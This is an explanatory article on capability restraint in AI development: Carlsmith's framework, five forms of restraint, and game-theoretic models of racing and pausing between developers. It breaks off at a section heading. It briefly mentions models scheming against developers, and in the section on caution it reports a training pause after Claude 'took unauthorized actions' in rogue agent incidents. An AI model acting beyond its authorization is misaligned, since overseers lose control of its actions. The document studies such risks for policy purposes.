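# Capability restraint in AI development: caution, resource limits, voluntary coordination, government enforcement and social pressure

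## What capability restraint is and the five forms it takes

Capability restraint is the ability to steer, slow or stop the development of more powerful AI when safety requires it. For example, a company might hold back a model until its safeguards work, a government might forbid certain training runs, or two rival states might agree to pause development. This usage follows *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025), part of a series of essays on how to build very capable AI without losing control of it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, March 19, 2026) covers the subject at greater length. Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at Anthropic, one of the companies that restraint would bind, and he writes in a personal capacity.

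A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all build them. Compute means the chips and computing time that developers use to train, run and experiment on models. Frontier work needs a great deal of compute, and the chips come from a very specific supply chain, which Carlsmith considers a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to slow AI development.

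### Restraint among the three security factors

According to Carlsmith, whether people keep control of advanced AI depends partly on technical facts that nobody gets to choose, such as which kinds of training lead a model to scheme against its developers, and partly on how well people respond. Carlsmith identifies three "security factors" in that response: safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Better methods for shaping a model's motives contribute to it, as does hardening the world's computer systems against a rogue AI. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be, for instance by testing models for dangerous capabilities.

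A simple model shows how they are related. It treats AI capability as height on a single scale. Every developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful systems it has built or deployed, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful systems it can build and deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. If a developer has reached level 4 and its safety range extends to level 5, it can build level 5 but must then wait until safety research extends the range to level 6. Restraint is whatever makes it wait. Risk evaluation supplies the measurements. If evaluators put the top of the range at 7 when it is really 5, they will approve two unsafe steps, and even a developer that is willing to stop won't know that it should.

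Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave, parts of which are covered in toxic slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a rather weak flashlight for finding it (risk evaluation). Restraint is their ability to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime.

The argument for being able to restrain AI development is that safety research takes time. Carlsmith puts a lot of weight on the possibility that AI systems will do most of that research, but it would still matter how much time they had. Some opponents grant that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down, yet they still reject slowing down. For those scenarios, he writes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die." Restraint could also be permanent. A civilization that never learned to make superintelligence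 (AI far beyond human ability) safe could decline to build it. Carlsmith calls that outcome "costly non-failure" because people would stay in control but give up some of the main benefits.

He also calls the model a toy and lists much of what it leaves out. Real capability has many dimensions, safety is a matter of probability, a developer that could build a system safely may still build it carelessly, and the risks that different developers create can interact. Perhaps the largest gap is that the model does not fix the top of the safety range. Someone who thinks AI is safe by default would set no upper limit at all, and the model gives no grounds for rejecting that view. The model explains the purpose of restraint, but whether to use it at a given moment depends on evidence about the risk.

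### The five forms

The 2025 essay gives five paradigm examples of capability restraint. The first is caution by individual actors. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes one kind of promise a developer might make. If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay if they are not ready.

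The second form is to limit a developer's options by restricting its access to compute, money or talent. American export controls on the sale of advanced AI chips to China are the familiar example.

The third form is voluntary coordination, which Carlsmith describes as mutual commitments with credible means of verifying them. On September 29, 2026, six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord fits the first part of Carlsmith's description better than the second, because signing it does not by itself give anyone a way to verify that the companies are keeping their commitments.

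The fourth form is the enforcement of safety norms, especially by governments. Carlsmith would make it illegal for a company to proceed with AI development that carries a meaningful risk of killing everyone, unless a neutral third party certifies that the company has met clear safety standards. He wants safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a step is acceptably safe) at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. He noted in March 2026 that this was vastly more than AI companies had to do.

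The last form includes the other social incentives and attitudes that affect a developer's choices, such as protests, boycotts, withdrawals of investment and public wariness of AI products. Hiscott and Hendrycks report the example of Team Human, a campaign that started in the fall of 2026 and demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

Carlsmith offers these as examples and does not say what principle divides them. One way to distinguish them is by which part of a developer's decision each one changes. For a company deciding whether to start training a much larger model, caution affects its own judgment of whether the run is worth the risk. A resource limit restricts its options, since it cannot start without the chips even if its managers are willing to take the risk. Coordination changes what the company expects its rivals to do, which matters a great deal if its main reason for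 going ahead is the belief that they will. Enforcement attaches a penalty to going ahead. Social pressure works through the company's reputation, the field's norms, and the staff, who can object or leave.

The five forms of capability restraint depend on different conditions. Caution restrains only developers that take the danger seriously. Restricting chips requires control over the supply, but not the developer's agreement. Promises between companies are worth little if the companies cannot check on each other, and a penalty deters only a company that expects to be caught. Protests have force only if the developer wants something from the protesters or from the people they persuade.

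### Where the forms overlap

A single measure often takes more than one of these forms. An export control on chips limits resources, but it is also enforcement, because a government imposes it and prosecutes smugglers. Carlsmith cites export controls as an example of norms that some nations enforce on others. *Coordinated Pausing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers pause certain work whenever a model of theirs fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers pause related work once they hear of it. The first of its four versions combines coordination with social pressure, since pausing is completely voluntary and developers comply because of public pressure.

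Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company, and their use can fall under three of the forms: caution, voluntary coordination and government enforcement. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed the company to hosting them whether or not anyone else did, and called on governments to require them of other frontier developers. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators and that the voluntary White House accord advocated similar steps across the industry. He also proposed writing the requirement into law.

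Actors can also combine forms of restraint deliberately. Carlsmith gives the example of states jointly empowering a third party to verify and enforce their agreement, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He also suggests that rivals could cooperate to build data centers in places or ways that leave them open to attack, so that each side could still stop the other if the agreement collapsed.

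### Individual and collective restraint

Across the five forms, Carlsmith distinguishes individual restraint, which one actor can carry out alone, from collective restraint, in which several actors slow down because of their dealings with one another or with an outside body such as a regulator.

Individual restraint has two main versions. A developer that is ahead can burn its lead, which means spending that time on safety. A company with a six-month lead can spend up to six months this way without falling behind. A developer can also drop out of the race, slowing or stopping even though others will overtake it. Carlsmith gives several reasons why one might do this. The risks of continuing may be too high, its leaders may refuse to cause a catastrophe even if someone else will, or they may want to take a little pressure off everyone else. A company that drops out can keep publishing safety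 research, and could put more of its resources into it.

Acting alone requires no one else's agreement. It also carries less risk of concentrating power, since that risk comes mostly from the mechanisms needed to hold many actors to the same rule. But a leading developer can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts, which may be very little time if everyone is rushing. When a company drops out, the remaining developers keep creating the risk it wanted to avoid.

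Caution almost by definition restrains a single developer, while agreements and laws usually bind several. Resource limits and social pressure can do either. A boycott might slow only one company, for example, and its competitors would then carry on much as if that company had dropped out of the race voluntarily.

Collective restraint can apply within one country or between countries. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about using domestic regulation to slow all the companies in one country, though still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms. He treats restraint between countries as the hardest case. No international body has the role that a national government has within its own country, and he doubts that creating one would be desirable, even if it lowered the risk from AI, because of the power it would hold.

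### Halting and pacing

Proposals also differ in how much they would stop. A halt aims to stop progress in dangerous capabilities until some condition is met. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft treaty would stop dangerous advances but leave people free to use current AI applications that are safe.

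Pacing means controlling when AI above a given level arrives, without necessarily stopping progress. Amodei writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

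In Carlsmith's model, a halt holds the capability frontier still, while pacing lets it rise as long as it stays inside the safety range. How much the two differ in practice depends on how fast safety research widens that range. Pacing barely slows developers if the range widens quickly, but if it hardly widens, a developer that paced itself honestly would come close to halting.

Carlsmith would rather have restraint that applies afresh at each new level of capability, with a real procedure for approving a further step once a developer has met the safety standard. He thinks it is misleading to picture one big pause after which the race resumes as before. Restraint can also mean choosing which kinds of AI to build. Anthony Aguirre, for instance, has argued for building "tool AI" instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith suspects that this would sacrifice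 more benefits than its supporters hope.

### Why the subject became urgent in 2026

Public calls to pause AI go back at least to 2023. Amodei thinks they made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Since then, AI has taken on a growing share of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public track how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. The end point of AI doing more of this work is recursive self-improvement, which *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. By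 that definition, Anthropic wrote, "we are not there yet." People also use the phrase more loosely, for any situation in which AI speeds up the creation of better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion." The worry for restraint is that if the capability frontier starts to rise much faster, people will have less time to notice that it is about to leave the safety range and to agree on what to do.

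Outsiders still find it hard to judge how large the speed-up is. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the evaluation organization METR studied Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Salvaggio, who is skeptical of the whole idea, notes that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

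Still, the people closest to the work have started asking for ways to slow it down. In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It also gives one reason companies don't slow down by themselves, which is that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that Amodei called for slower progress in September and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time, and asked whether the industry should be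 allowed to police itself.

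## Why developers race and when slowing down is stable

A developer deciding whether to slow down has to guess what its rivals will do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard if both men would prefer it. The answer depends largely on which of two simple games the developers are playing.

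### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects in separate rooms. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five. Game theorists call confessing the dominant choice because it shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does (from one year to none, or from ten to five). So both confess and serve five years, though each would have served only one if both had stayed silent. A promise to stay silent doesn't help, because a suspect who believed it would still do better by confessing.

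In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, and half a stag is worth more than a hare. Either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other goes after hares gets nothing. Each hunter's best choice therefore depends on what the other does. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by switching alone. Both hunters prefer the first, but hunting the stag makes sense only for a hunter who is confident that the other will do the same.

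If AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, each developer will race even when sure that the others are willing to slow down, so restraint requires changing the payoffs, for example with a penalty. Credible reassurance may be enough if AI development is instead a stag hunt, because no developer gains by breaking an agreement it expects the others to keep.

Advocates of racing usually assume the first game. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out that assumption as a payoff matrix and then dispute it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Katzke and Futerman (2024) also reject it. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it is so dangerous that states that care about survival face a "trust dilemma", which is close to a stag hunt.

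### A worked example

Carlsmith gives figures for a race between two countries. If one side rushes alone, it expects a 50% chance of human extinction. If only its rival rushes, it expects 60%, because it trusts its own safety work more. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%.

Carlsmith puts no numbers on how much each side cares about who wins, so the following values are purely illustrative. Let survival under a side's own global order be worth 1, survival under the rival's order 0.2, survival under a shared order 0.6, and extinction 0. If both rush, each wins half the time. The payoffs to one side are then:

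| | Rival slows | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | 0.54 (90% × 0.6) | 0.08 (40% × 0.2) |
| **Rush** | 0.50 (50% × 1) | 0.29 (the average of 0.50 and 0.08) |

The rival faces the same payoffs. Each developer does better by slowing if the other slows (0.54 versus 0.50) and by rushing if the other rushes (0.29 versus 0.08), which makes the game a stag hunt.

Mutual slowing is fragile, though. Slowing down gains a government only 0.04 over rushing if its rival also slows, but loses it 0.21 if the rival rushes. If *p* is the probability that the rival will slow, slowing is the better bet only when 0.04 × *p* is greater than 0.21 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 84%, so two governments that were each 80% sure the other would slow would both rush.

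Small changes in the values can also change the game. If the shared order is worth 0.5 instead of 0.6, slowing together gives each side 0.45, less than the 0.50 from rushing alone. Rushing is then the dominant strategy, even though both sides would do better slowing together than rushing together (0.45 against 0.29), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a stag hunt again once the shared order is worth more than about 0.56, and at 0.7 the confidence needed drops to 62%.

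The table also favors racing by assuming that each side believes it is ten percentage points safer than the other, though they can't both be right. If both put the risk at 55% no matter who rushes, the confidence each side needs before slowing falls from 84% to 67%. Carlsmith points out that two rushed projects may fail for different reasons, so a second one adds danger. If both sides finished their AI and the two failures were independent, humanity would survive only 20% of the time, both rushing would have an expected value of 0.12, and each side would need only 50% confidence to slow. If two projects carried a still higher risk, slowing could become the best choice whatever the rival did.

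### How much danger makes racing a mistake

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, reached a similar conclusion by modifying an ordinary arms race. In the ordinary race, weapons cost one unit, and a side with more weapons takes all ten units the other side owns. A side that builds alone gains nine units, and a side that doesn't build while its rival does loses ten. Each side does better by building whatever the other does, so both build and end up one unit poorer. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, everyone is destroyed. In this "suicide race", a rival's ability to build is no reason to build as well.

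In the case between them, building has a 50% chance of destroying everyone. Building alone then yields −1 on average, because it uses one unit and is equally likely to gain or lose ten. If neither side builds, both get 0. If both build, each gets −6 on average, and a side that holds back while the other builds gets −10. Each side therefore does best by doing whatever the other does.

With these payoffs, the game is an arms race when the chance of doom is below 45%, a stag hunt from there to 90%, and a suicide race above that. Grace says the parameters are made up, so these boundaries shouldn't be taken as estimates. In particular, the loss from extinction is surely more than ten times the cost of building the AI. If the loss were 100 units instead of ten, the stag hunt would begin at a risk of about 8%. So someone who thinks doom is unlikely could still be in a stag hunt if they think it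 would be bad enough.

Grace also tried a model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of any safety work also helps the rival. In one run, unaligned AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival put everything into speed. The best response was still to put everything into safety, even though this guaranteed losing the race, because making the winner's AI safer was worth more than a chance of winning. Grace doubts that these models are very good, but they do show that knowing the other side is racing isn't enough to decide whether to race.

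### Trust and self-fulfilling expectations

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied the same reasoning to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They use "cooperation" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, so companies can cooperate and still compete over everything else. They compare the expected value of cooperating with that of defecting, given the probability that the other company cooperates, which is the calculation behind the 84% figure.

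Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. The first is trust, meaning a higher probability that the other side will cooperate. The other four correspond to the cells of the table: a larger gain from cooperating together, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from taking advantage of a cooperative rival, and a worse result when everyone defects. Close competition makes cooperation less likely because it raises the gain from defecting, which gives each company less reason to trust the others. They note that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but one that solves a stag hunt may not solve a prisoner's dilemma.

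Distrust also reinforces itself. If one company visibly loses confidence in another, the second has reason to lose confidence in the first. Carlsmith applies this to AI, warning that people in a stag hunt who announce that their opponents will obviously defect, and so defect themselves, can make the prediction come true. The two governments that were 80% sure of each other would each see the other rush and conclude that its doubts had been justified. Askell and colleagues raise the same worry about their own method. To study a bad case, they assume that companies care only about profit, but they find this implausible and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

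Repeated dealings help, because a company can show early on that it keeps its word and can retaliate if others don't. But trusting a rival is still risky. In the version of the worked game where the shared order is worth 0.5, a developer that trusts its rival gets only 0.08 if the rival acts rationally. The two versions differ only in how much each side values a shared future, so a developer may not know which one its rival thinks it is playing.

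### Trading precaution for speed

These games offer only two choices, but a real developer can also take some precautions and skip others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a level of precaution, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

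A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 teams don't care which of them succeeds safely, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the worked game, the rival's order is worth 0.2, so enmity is 0.8. The maximum µ measures how much skill matters. Cutting corners can add at most 1 to a score, so skill mostly decides the race when µ is large.

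Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's. Both choose the same level of precaution, *s*, and each wins half the time. Now suppose one team reduces its precaution by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ.
- In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/2.

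Teams keep reducing *s* until the gain equals the loss, which happens when *s* = µ/(2*e*). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(2*e*), or zero once µ reaches 2*e*.

When each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weighing gain against loss in the same way leads a team with capability *x* to take precaution *x*/(1 + *e*), so weaker teams take less precaution. The stronger team wins, and if capabilities are random, the winner's averages 2µ/3. The risk is therefore 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + *e*)), provided µ is below 1 + *e*.

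If the teams know everything, the outcome depends on the size of the lead, Δ. When the leader takes precaution *s*, the follower can catch up only by cutting its own precaution to *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the most precaution the leader can take without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader takes 30% of full precaution and the chance of disaster is 70%. The average gap between two random capabilities is µ/3, so the overall risk is 1 − µ/(3*e*) when µ is no greater than *e*.

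The paper's formulas, which also cover larger values of µ and more teams, give these risks of disaster:

| Setting | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

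The risk falls when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the weak teams that gamble are unlikely to win against many competitors.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own capability or their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. This could be an argument for secrecy, but Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. In the model, somebody always builds the AI, and no team can wait for safety research to catch up. Because the model leaves out waiting, the option that matters most for restraint, it helps explain how a race erodes precaution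 but can't be used to predict whether teams would agree not to race.

### Models in which developers can stop

More recent models include that option. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race toward superintelligence or pause. A racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. The outcome depends mainly on how bad that would be relative to the value of winning safely. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both states race when the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 the game is a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each state pauses whatever the other does. With more uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, racing gives a less certain advantage, and the two boundaries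 fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

When one player is ahead, the two have different thresholds for slowing down. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both followed the same policy. In the first of those settings, the leader pauses regardless of what its rival does once the catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good, but the laggard keeps racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6. In between, the leader slows down and the laggard tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

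They conclude that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people commonly assume, because concern about AI has been rising. Their evidence is mostly opinion polls, expert statements and new government institutes. It shows growing worry, but not how heavily a government would weigh the risk of losing control of AI against the risk of falling behind. Two of the seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition.

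Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have studied both why developers race and when they might cooperate. Abraham, Kavner and Moon frame the race as a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that adding risks that accumulate over time to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

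Timing also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. Every advance of the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If the firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

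They then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust, meaning the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational, is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster. At high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. In one of their numerical examples, news of a stop takes two periods to arrive on average and a continuing race brings disaster after one. Middling trust then begins at about 9%, and high trust at about 17%. Those figures are far below 84% because an endless race in this model is certain to end in disaster, so even a small chance of stopping together is worth a lot. Faster news isn't always better, because it rewards the firm that stops first but also gives each firm a reason to keep going until it has seen the other stop.

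In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment and can slow down and speed up again. A safety threshold rises steadily, and both firms risk disaster whenever the leading firm is above it. This is Carlsmith's picture of a capability frontier and a safety range, with profits added.

Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the danger of racing, expressed as a hazard rate, is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain pacing. Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, much as in a stag hunt. Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing is not. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries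 are 0.5 and 1. If safety progress speeds up to *g* = 0.75, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and pacing becomes easier to sustain because the firms give up less growth. Safety research therefore widens the safety range and also makes restraint more attractive to the firms.

The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so they may race even when the risk is far too high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about losses to others would find pacing easier to sustain.

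They also consider models that a company has built but not released. If rivals learn of progress only at release, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before anyone responds. At intermediate risk, pacing then survives only if rivals learn of progress soon enough, which supports using embedded evaluators who can report on internal models. This is compatible with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, because a different kind of information is involved. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind has an incentive to cut corners, but learning that the rival is keeping its promise removes a reason to break one's own. An evaluator inside a company might reveal both, so it matters what the evaluator publishes.

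### Players who do not fit the models

All these results depend on players who understand their own payoffs, which experiments can help check. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a repeated race in which two companies choose a safe or an unsafe step each round. The safe step adds 1 unit of progress and the unsafe step adds 1.5, and each race lasts nine rounds on average. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies that always play safe expect 59 points each, while two that always play unsafe each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster at the end. Both therefore do better if they always play safe once the risk exceeds about 13%, yet the unsafe step remains tempting in every round. That paper's finding that falling behind drives unsafe development matches how the laggard behaves in Roussel and colleagues'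 model. But a disaster in this game wipes out only the company that took the risk, so the game is a poor test of how people behave when the danger is shared.

Developers may also race because they misunderstand their situation. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to cities rushing to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The cities are racing, but that doesn't show that racing is in their interest. This matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and giving up on coordination. If developers are wrong about the payoffs, better evidence about the danger could change what they do without any treaty.

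The hardest case is an actor that doesn't believe in the danger. Carlsmith notes that such an actor fits neither the stag hunt nor the prisoner's dilemma. Unlike a stag hunter, it will rush whatever it expects others to do, and unlike a prisoner, it doesn't prefer a world where everyone slows to one where everyone rushes. In the worked example, a rival that puts the risk of extinction at zero expects 1 from rushing alone and 0.6 whether both sides race or both slow. Any disadvantage from delay, or any belief that it is more likely to win, therefore makes it prefer the race. Reassuring this rival that others will slow down doesn't help, because it isn't rushing out of fear that they will cheat. With the 84% threshold, a developer that sees even a one-in-five chance that its rival is such an actor will rush too, although they may both fear the same thing.

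## Caution by a single developer

A developer can slow down even if it cannot count on its rivals to do the same. It can hold back or delay a particular model, use up its lead, or drop out of the race. Companies have mostly chosen the first option, since a short delay need not make them lose their place.

### Holding back or delaying a model

A company can delay training a model, keep a finished model in-house, offer it only to selected customers, or release it with some abilities blocked. Any of these gives the company time to fix a known problem, such as safeguards that users can get around. But limiting release doesn't restrict how staff use the model, and they may already be using it to build a stronger one. A company can therefore keep a model from the public without slowing its development of more capable models.

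In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. These organizations used the model to secure their own software through Project Glasswing. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them. The Next Web reported that on June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

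The general public waited about two months, then got a version that excluded the most dangerous uses. This gave defenders a head start. Anthropic lost little competitive ground, since Fable 5 topped every major benchmark when it came out. But the restriction only limited who could use the model, and Anthropic remained free to build the next one.

Companies have also interrupted training. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic disclosed several incidents in July and then, for several weeks, stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, where models practice tasks and are rewarded for success. It also paused outside cybersecurity tests of those models. Most of the training had resumed by September. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026)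 notes that Anthropic was the second leading lab to reveal such a pause, after OpenAI paused some of its own work. Both companies paused after something had gone wrong, which is easier to defend than pausing because of a forecast.

### Burning a lead

A company that is ahead can delay for up to the length of its lead without falling behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An American company acting alone can therefore delay for a few months at most. Using the longer lead over China would require all the American companies to slow down together, which no single developer can arrange.

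Whether a few months would help depends on how much safety work is left. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). On that view, even a 12-month lead covers only a small part of the time needed. But if the remaining work is a security upgrade or a few more rounds of testing, a short lead could cover all of it. An extra month may also help more later on, if AI systems are doing most of the safety research by then.

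The leader also has to know that it is ahead. Rivals have unreleased models, and a company that overestimates its lead may use time it doesn't have. A company can also lose its lead suddenly if someone steals its model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which is one reason to spend some of the lead time on security.

Another problem is that a developer must first get a lead, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field." If several developers race to build a lead that would let them slow down later, they may end up close together, with less time than they started with.

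### Dropping out

A developer that drops out no longer faces this problem, but it also loses its position. Its staff are then free to work on safety research. One motive Carlsmith lists is following the policy you hope everyone in the same situation would follow, even if you don't expect them to.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the leading companies should stop AI development unilaterally. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. He sides with the position known as SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), which people concerned about AI risk debated in the fall of 2026.

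The main objection to one developer pausing alone is that less careful companies would then lead the race. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argues that stopping alone is a bad bet for a company that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it goes fast itself and a 60% chance if someone else does.

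Dropping out is a bad bet only under some further assumptions. The loss is 20 points only if the company would certainly win by staying. If it would win half the time, staying gives a 70% chance of a good outcome and leaving gives 60%. Leaving might also change what rivals do. Suppose it had some chance of setting off a general slowdown, and that a slowdown raised the odds of a good outcome to 90%. Leaving would then be the better choice for a company with an even chance of winning if the chance of a slowdown were above one in three. For a company sure of winning, it would have to be above two in three. These last figures are illustrative, and nobody has a good estimate of how rivals would react. Someone who thinks they would hire the company's staff and carry on will put the chance of a slowdown near zero.

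A company can also influence its rivals by staying in the race. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice at Anthropic attracted them, and says that after a few such conversations the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He believes the effect is strongest for the leading company, but adds in a footnote that it works to some extent for companies that are behind. Mowshowitz (2026) builds on this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it doesn't need to lead the race to superintelligence to do so, and that running both races isn't worthwhile if the practices at the "top" are still inadequate. This suggests that a company could stay close to the front and let another set the pace, an option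 that the argument over dropping out tends to overlook.

### How a company decides whether to stop

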